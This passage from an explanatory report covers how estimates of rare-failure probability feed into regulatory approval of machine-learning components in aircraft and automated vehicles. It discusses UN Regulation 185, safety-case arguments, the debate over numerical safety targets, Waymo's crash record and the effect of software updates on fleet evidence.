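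The FAA has also criticised the draft industry standard for focusing on how developers build a model instead of how well the finished model works. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Of the approaches in the table, this comes closest to requiring a failure estimate. However, expected error describes the model's predictions, so engineers would still have to account for clustered errors and the fallback to get a failure probability per landing.

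The FAA's research on runtime monitors has not yet produced a general rule. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on work from 2021 to 2024, assessed ways to reduce risk, including monitors and plans for handling failures in flight. It recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring. Until such standards exist, an applicant who wants credit for a monitor has to negotiate it with the FAA for each project.

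For now, most of the learned components these rules allow do not need the most advanced estimation methods. The FAA's limits for minor and major failure conditions are 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. By the rule of three, supporting these limits would take about 3,000 and 300,000 simulated hours without a failure, which random sampling can often provide. Importance sampling and surrogate models save the most work at 10⁻⁷ and below, where EASA does not yet accept learned components and the industry committee has not agreed on guidance.

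## How failure estimates enter the approval of automated road vehicles

Under the new UN rules for automated driving, a manufacturer submits a safety case, and the approving authority decides whether to accept it. The rules have no equivalent of the FAA's table of allowed probabilities. A failure probability can support the safety case, but only if the manufacturer also shows that the figure applies to real roads.

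A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the vehicle. The evidence might be test results or traffic records, and the argument consists of the reasons and assumptions that connect this evidence to the claim. Assessors look for defeaters, which are facts that would invalidate the argument even if all the evidence is accurate.

### A safety case for one manoeuvre

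In an invented example, a company claims that its robotaxi will hit a vehicle cutting in ahead of it at most once in 10 million miles. The claim covers one city's highways, in dry weather and daylight. The argument is a multiplication:

(collisions per simulated cut-in) × (allowance for simulator error) × (cut-ins per mile)

= 10⁻⁶ × 2 × 1/20 = 10⁻⁷ per mile

Each number rests on a claim of its own, and the result also depends on two claims that don't appear in the formula.

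| Supporting claim | Evidence | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At most one simulated cut-in in a million ends in a collision | 3 million random runs without a collision | Many runs reused the same random seeds |
| Real collisions are at most twice as likely as simulated ones | Matching manoeuvres on a test track | Test drivers cut in more gently than real drivers |
| Vehicles cut in at most once every 20 miles | 100,000 miles of recorded traffic | The recordings leave out rush hour |
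| The robotaxi drives itself only on dry roads in daylight | Tests of its rain sensor | The sensor misses light rain |
| The robotaxis run the software that the company tested | Release records | The company installs an update |

If another vehicle cuts in front of the robotaxi every five miles during rush hour, the calculated limit for those hours is one collision in 2.5 million miles. The claim then no longer holds, even though the simulation was accurate. The company can exclude rush hour from the claim or make the robotaxi better at avoiding collisions.

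The claim about simulator error is the hardest to support. Checking it by counting collisions on a test track would take millions of cut-ins, so the company would have to compare how close the real and simulated cars came to colliding.

The chances of error also add up, so if the company is 95 per cent confident in each of the three numbers, its confidence in the result may be as low as 85 per cent. For 95 per cent overall, it needs about 98.3 per cent for each number, which raises the number of clean runs needed from 3 million to 4.1 million. By the same calculation, the 2,000 collision-free runs in the Torc study would support a limit of only one collision in about 6,700 miles.

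Even a sound argument here covers only one manoeuvre. To claim that the whole vehicle is safe enough, the company needs similar arguments for junctions, pedestrians and every other hazard it can identify, and an argument that its list of hazards is reasonably complete.

### What the two UN rules require

The UN forum on vehicle standards adopted both versions of its rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 to the 1998 agreement. The table combines the main duties described in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, and by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group. Both descriptions are based on the draft global regulation.

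| Element | What the manufacturer does | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manages risk from development through to service | Audits the system |
| Testing | Tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and shows that its test tools are credible | Assesses the tools and may run its own tests |
| Safety case | Argues that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk, and obtains an independent review | Assesses the claims, arguments and evidence |
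| Monitoring in service | Records data, investigates incidents and reports serious ones | Receives the reports |

A failure probability would mostly enter the approval process through the safety case, and its credibility would depend on the work in the testing row. Some requirements still have no matching provision for assessing them. A UK paper dated 30 September 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists examples in Regulation No. 185.

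Another open question is whether end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing a path, need their own requirements. Japan has proposed that the UN group consider this, since it is difficult to see how these systems reach decisions or to find the cause of an accident. Their manufacturers can't easily build a safety case from separate arguments about perception and planning, so more of the case has to rest on black-box tests of the whole system.

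Regulation No. 185 can enter into force on 30 January 2027 at the earliest, when the six-month objection period ends. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, which does not match the United Nations treaty notice for the regulation. Once it is in force, authorities in countries such as the UK can use it to approve vehicles. Some members, including Australia, do not issue approvals.

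According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the forum's vote establishes the global regulation, but each country then starts its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that decides it cannot adopt it explains why in writing. China told the forum's working party on automated vehicles in January that its national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

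### Three standards without a number

Under the three general standards in the draft global regulation, the driving system must be free from unreasonable risk, must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, and must not cause collisions. Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft.

Taken literally, the standard on collisions sets their allowed probability at zero, which no amount of testing can demonstrate. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that sensors can become blocked and other road users unpredictable. It wants regulators to judge collisions by whether the risk was unreasonable.

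Whether an automated vehicle is safer than a human driver depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Suppose people have one injury crash per million miles on average, and drunk, tired or distracted drivers account for 10 per cent of the miles and 40 per cent of the crashes. The remaining drivers then have 0.67 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi with 0.8 crashes per million miles has a rate 20 per cent lower than the average driver's but 20 per cent higher than that of drivers who are sober, rested and attentive.

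A proposed passage in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, leaves this choice to the manufacturer, who must explain how it defines and applies the concept. The manufacturer may compare its system with a reference driver, assess the system's behaviour, or combine the two, and none of these approaches is presumed to be better.

The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes how to test a system's response when it has to hand over or stop. It removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size and encourages manufacturers to justify their number of scenarios in their own words. Manufacturers can still submit a failure probability with a confidence interval, but they can also argue from a selection of scenarios that doesn't support a probability estimate.

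### Self-certification in the United States

The US voted for the global regulation, but Sidley predicts the country will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal law requires safety standards to be objective enough for them to determine whether they comply, and a phrase such as "competent and careful" is not that objective.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the global regulation but opposed any US version that conflicts with self-certification. It argues that reviewing a safety case before a vehicle goes on sale amounts to type approval, which NHTSA lacks the legal authority, staff and facilities to carry out. It would accept a separate regulation that requires manufacturers to document their safety cases and lets NHTSA audit them. It also worries that these documents, which record known risks, could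 be used against manufacturers in court.

The group is less consistent about measurement. It rejects the comparison with human drivers because nobody can yet quantify it, and asks for measurable acceptance criteria based on scenarios. But the criterion it prefers in the meantime, "absence of unreasonable risk", is no easier to quantify.

The US is moving slowly towards its own version of a safety case. On 31 July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA opened a year-long comment period on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and advanced test methods. The Department of Transportation's planned standards on driving competency could go further because they would be binding.

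For now, federal oversight mostly begins after a vehicle is on the road. Companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and NHTSA asked in 2026 to renew this requirement for three years with a smaller reporting burden. A simulated failure probability can therefore influence a company's decision to launch, but no federal official has to accept the estimate before the launch.

### Should there be a numerical limit?

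Several groups want regulators to set a numerical safety threshold. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) has asked for acceptance criteria stricter than current accident rates, based on recent data for the same area and type of service. Some respondents to a British consultation suggested requiring automated vehicles to have a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to perform as well as the safest drivers.

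The best argument for a numerical safety requirement is that a vehicle can fail to meet it. If a manufacturer chooses its own definition of a careful driver, it can pick one that its vehicle satisfies. Without a numerical requirement, two authorities can also reach opposite decisions on the same evidence. A numerical requirement can also prevent excessive caution, because delaying approval of a vehicle that is measurably safer than human drivers leads to avoidable deaths.

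Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, reply that an average can hide risks that people would find unacceptable. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. A less extreme invented case shows the same problem:

| | Deaths per billion miles, human drivers | Deaths per billion miles, automated vehicles |
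|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 10 | 4 |
| Pedestrians | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 8 |

Total deaths fall by 38 per cent, but pedestrian deaths rise by a third. Pedestrians would face a higher risk so that people in cars could be safer. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warns that aggregate comparisons can hide important differences.

Under the law, a good average safety record does not excuse an individual violation. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot plead 40 years of safe driving, and Koopman and Widen think the same should apply when a computer is driving. They point out that Tesla had to recall vehicles whose software let them pass stop signs without fully stopping.

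Supporters of a numerical limit can answer that regulators should set a separate one for each group. This would expose the problem in the table but require far more evidence. By the rule of three, about 230 million miles without any death would show that the overall death rate is no worse than for human drivers. Showing the same for pedestrians would take a billion miles without a pedestrian death, and for children near school buses it would take far more. A rule that the vehicle must always stop for a school bus is much easier to test, because engineers can simulate thousands of such encounters.

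In *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for Great Britain, the Department for Transport decided against a numerical target. Its reasons are mainly practical: early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, crash rates vary between types of road, police records are unreliable in some areas, and crash statistics arrive too late to inform the first approval. The draft principles instead describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law. Under one principle, vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

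The Department for Transport assumes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will have as few crashes. This is plausible for people, because an examiner who watches someone drive well for an hour can assume that the person would also recognise a fallen tree or a child in fancy dress. A machine-learning system might drive just as well for that hour but fail to recognise either. Estimates of the probability of rare failures are therefore needed alongside behavioural tests, even if the law sets no limit on that probability.

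Koopman and Widen accept that being safer than human drivers is necessary, though not sufficient. The remaining dispute is whether a regulator should set a limit that nobody can check before approval. As a reasonable compromise, each manufacturer could state its predicted crash rates, by type of road user, before launch. The authority would not have to treat these predictions as proven, but the fleet's record could later show that they were wrong.

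### What a fleet's record adds

The approved vehicles soon provide evidence that no simulation can. Let the pre-approval estimate carry as much weight as a₀ crashes in b₀ miles. If the fleet then has a crashes in b miles, a standard Bayesian formula gives the revised rate:

(a₀ + a)/(b₀ + b)

Suppose a company predicts 0.2 serious crashes per million miles, but its fleet actually has 0.5.

| Weight given to the prediction | Revised rate after 5 crashes in 10 million miles | Revised rate after 25 crashes in 50 million miles |
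|---|---|---|
| 2 crashes in 10 million miles | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 20 crashes in 100 million miles | 0.23 | 0.30 |

An assessor who trusts the simulator too much will take longer to notice that it was wrong.

Fleet data can test the inputs to a safety case much sooner than the collision rate calculated from them. In the robotaxi example, the company claimed one cut-in every 20 miles. If the true figure is one every eight miles, the fleet will record about 250 cut-ins in its first 2,000 miles rather than the expected 100. The company then has to raise its limit on the collision rate from one in 10 million miles to one in 4 million, without waiting for a collision.

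Near misses also accumulate faster than crashes, but they are harder to interpret. The European Commission tested several warning measures on US driving records that included 1,402 crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. When a crash was paired with a stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly indicated which was the crash about 88 per cent of the time. A typical warning threshold with that accuracy would catch 80 per cent of crashes and wrongly flag 20 per cent of normal driving. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, only about one warning in 25,000 would come from a crash. Such a measure can show that a fleet is starting to follow other cars too closely, but it cannot directly give a crash rate.

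### Waymo's crash record

The best-known fleet comparison comes from Waymo's driverless taxis in the US. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's own research, which covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025, and a separate study of insurance claims.

| Outcome | Miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injuries | 56.7 million | 85% |
| Crashes that injured pedestrians | 56.7 million | 92% |
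| Crashes that injured cyclists | 56.7 million | 82% |
| Crashes that injured motorcyclists | 56.7 million | 82% |
| Property damage claims | 25.3 million | 88% |
| Bodily injury claims | 25.3 million | 92% |

These reductions partly address the objection about averages, because they extend to people outside the car. They are also much larger than the 20 per cent improvement that Kalra and Paddock used in their mileage calculations, so it takes much less driving to establish them.

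The Department for Transport gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so their precision is unclear. An 85 per cent reduction could mean three crashes where the human rate predicts 20, or 30 where it predicts 200. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction would run from 56 to 97 per cent in the first case and from 79 to 90 per cent in the second. Both would be strong evidence of an improvement, but its size would be much less certain in the first case.

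The Department for Transport describes Waymo's results as better than those of an average human driver, which is a lower standard than a careful and competent driver. It warns that the results may not apply to other companies or to Britain. Waymo conducted the crash research itself, although that research was peer reviewed, and supplied the data for the insurance study.

Before these results, Koopman and Widen identified several ways such comparisons can mislead. Road type alone can skew them, since the death rate on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is five times that on its safest. A new robotaxi may also have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The braking could account for the whole improvement even if the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. Comparing robotaxis with recent human-driven cars on the same streets would correct for much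 of this.

They also want comparisons to include crashes that were not the automated vehicle's fault. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason might be hit from behind twice as often as other cars, with the driver behind at fault every time. Insurance data that include only claims against the robotaxi's operator could miss this pattern.

Any explanation based on road type or newer equipment would have to account for a very large difference. A fivefold gap is an 80 per cent reduction, so it could in principle produce most of the result, but only if the human benchmark came from much more dangerous roads. There is therefore good evidence that this fleet had fewer injury crashes than average drivers, but weaker evidence on how much of the reduction is due to the software.

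### Why deaths are still hard to compare

Koopman and Widen give the US death rate as about one per 74 million miles. Over 56.7 million miles, a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would average 0.77 deaths and have a 46 per cent chance of none. If a fleet had no deaths over that distance, we could only conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is less than about four times the human rate.

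A single death raises the estimated rate from zero to 30 per cent above the human rate, with an interval from about one-thirtieth of the human rate to seven times it. The result of the comparison could then depend on whether it includes a death in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi.

The test is harder to pass in Britain because the roads are safer, with about one death per 192 million miles. Showing that automated vehicles match that rate would take 576 million miles without a death, or 26 years for the fleet of 100 continuously driven cars in the RAND study.

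Researchers can try to predict deaths from less serious crashes, but this assumes that the mix of crashes stays the same. In RAND's figures, human drivers cause about 71 reported injuries for every death. Suppose an automated fleet reduces injuries by 80 per cent by avoiding low-speed collisions, but has the same death rate as human drivers because it occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at high speed. It would have about 14 injuries for every death, and a prediction based on injuries would put deaths at a fifth of the actual number.

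### When the software changes

A fleet's miles accumulate over many versions of its software, and an update can change how the vehicle behaves. Suppose a fleet drives 12 million miles on each version, and an assessor considers old miles less relevant after every update. If each update leaves a share d of their relevance, the total useful distance can never exceed

12 million × (1 + d + d² + …) = 12 million/(1 − d)

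| Relevance kept after each update, d | Most miles the record can ever be worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 million |
| 50% | 24 million |
| 90% | 120 million |
| 95% | 240 million |

The fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than US drivers, so about 95 per cent of the earlier evidence would have to carry over to each update. An assessor could defend that figure for a change to the passenger display, but hardly for a newly trained perception network. Conservative Bayesian inference is a stricter alternative that requires the assessor to state how likely the new version is to be no worse than the old one.

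Discounting old miles doesn't account for the worst possibility, that an update gives every vehicle that receives it the same serious fault at once. For example, a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day might receive an update that causes one serious crash per 100,000 miles. If the company needs two days after the first crash to find the cause and restore the old version, about nine more crashes will happen in that time. If it first installs the update on only 30 cars, the first crash will take about 22 days to happen, but an average of only 0.09 more will follow during the two-day response.

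Shared software also makes confidence intervals too narrow if they treat crashes as independent. Koopman and Widen mention overloaded phone networks and power cuts that disable traffic lights as events that could affect hundreds of cars together. If a fleet's 30 crashes happened in three clusters of ten, they would provide roughly as much evidence as three independent crashes. The interval for the 85 per cent reduction would then widen from 79–90 per cent to about 56–97 per cent.

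Authorities have not settled how much new evidence an update requires. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that regulators audit how a company manages its AI, including how it trains, tests and changes its models, so they need not approve each model update again. This resembles development assurance in aviation and would let companies fix dangerous faults quickly, but a well-run process does not show that a particular update has left the failure rate unchanged. Companies could support that claim by rerunning the simulations behind the original estimate, adding every failure they have found since, before the update reaches the whole fleet.

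Monitoring can then check the prediction if everyone counts the same events. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that under the draft UN definitions, an injury could be reportable even if it needed only a bandage from a pharmacy, and that a car might need towing because of a minor broken sensor. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so a fleet that reports such events will look worse than they do unless analysts apply the same threshold to both. In Great Britain, the Department for Transport will have to publish a yearly assessment of how approved vehicles perform, including whether they make the roads safer.
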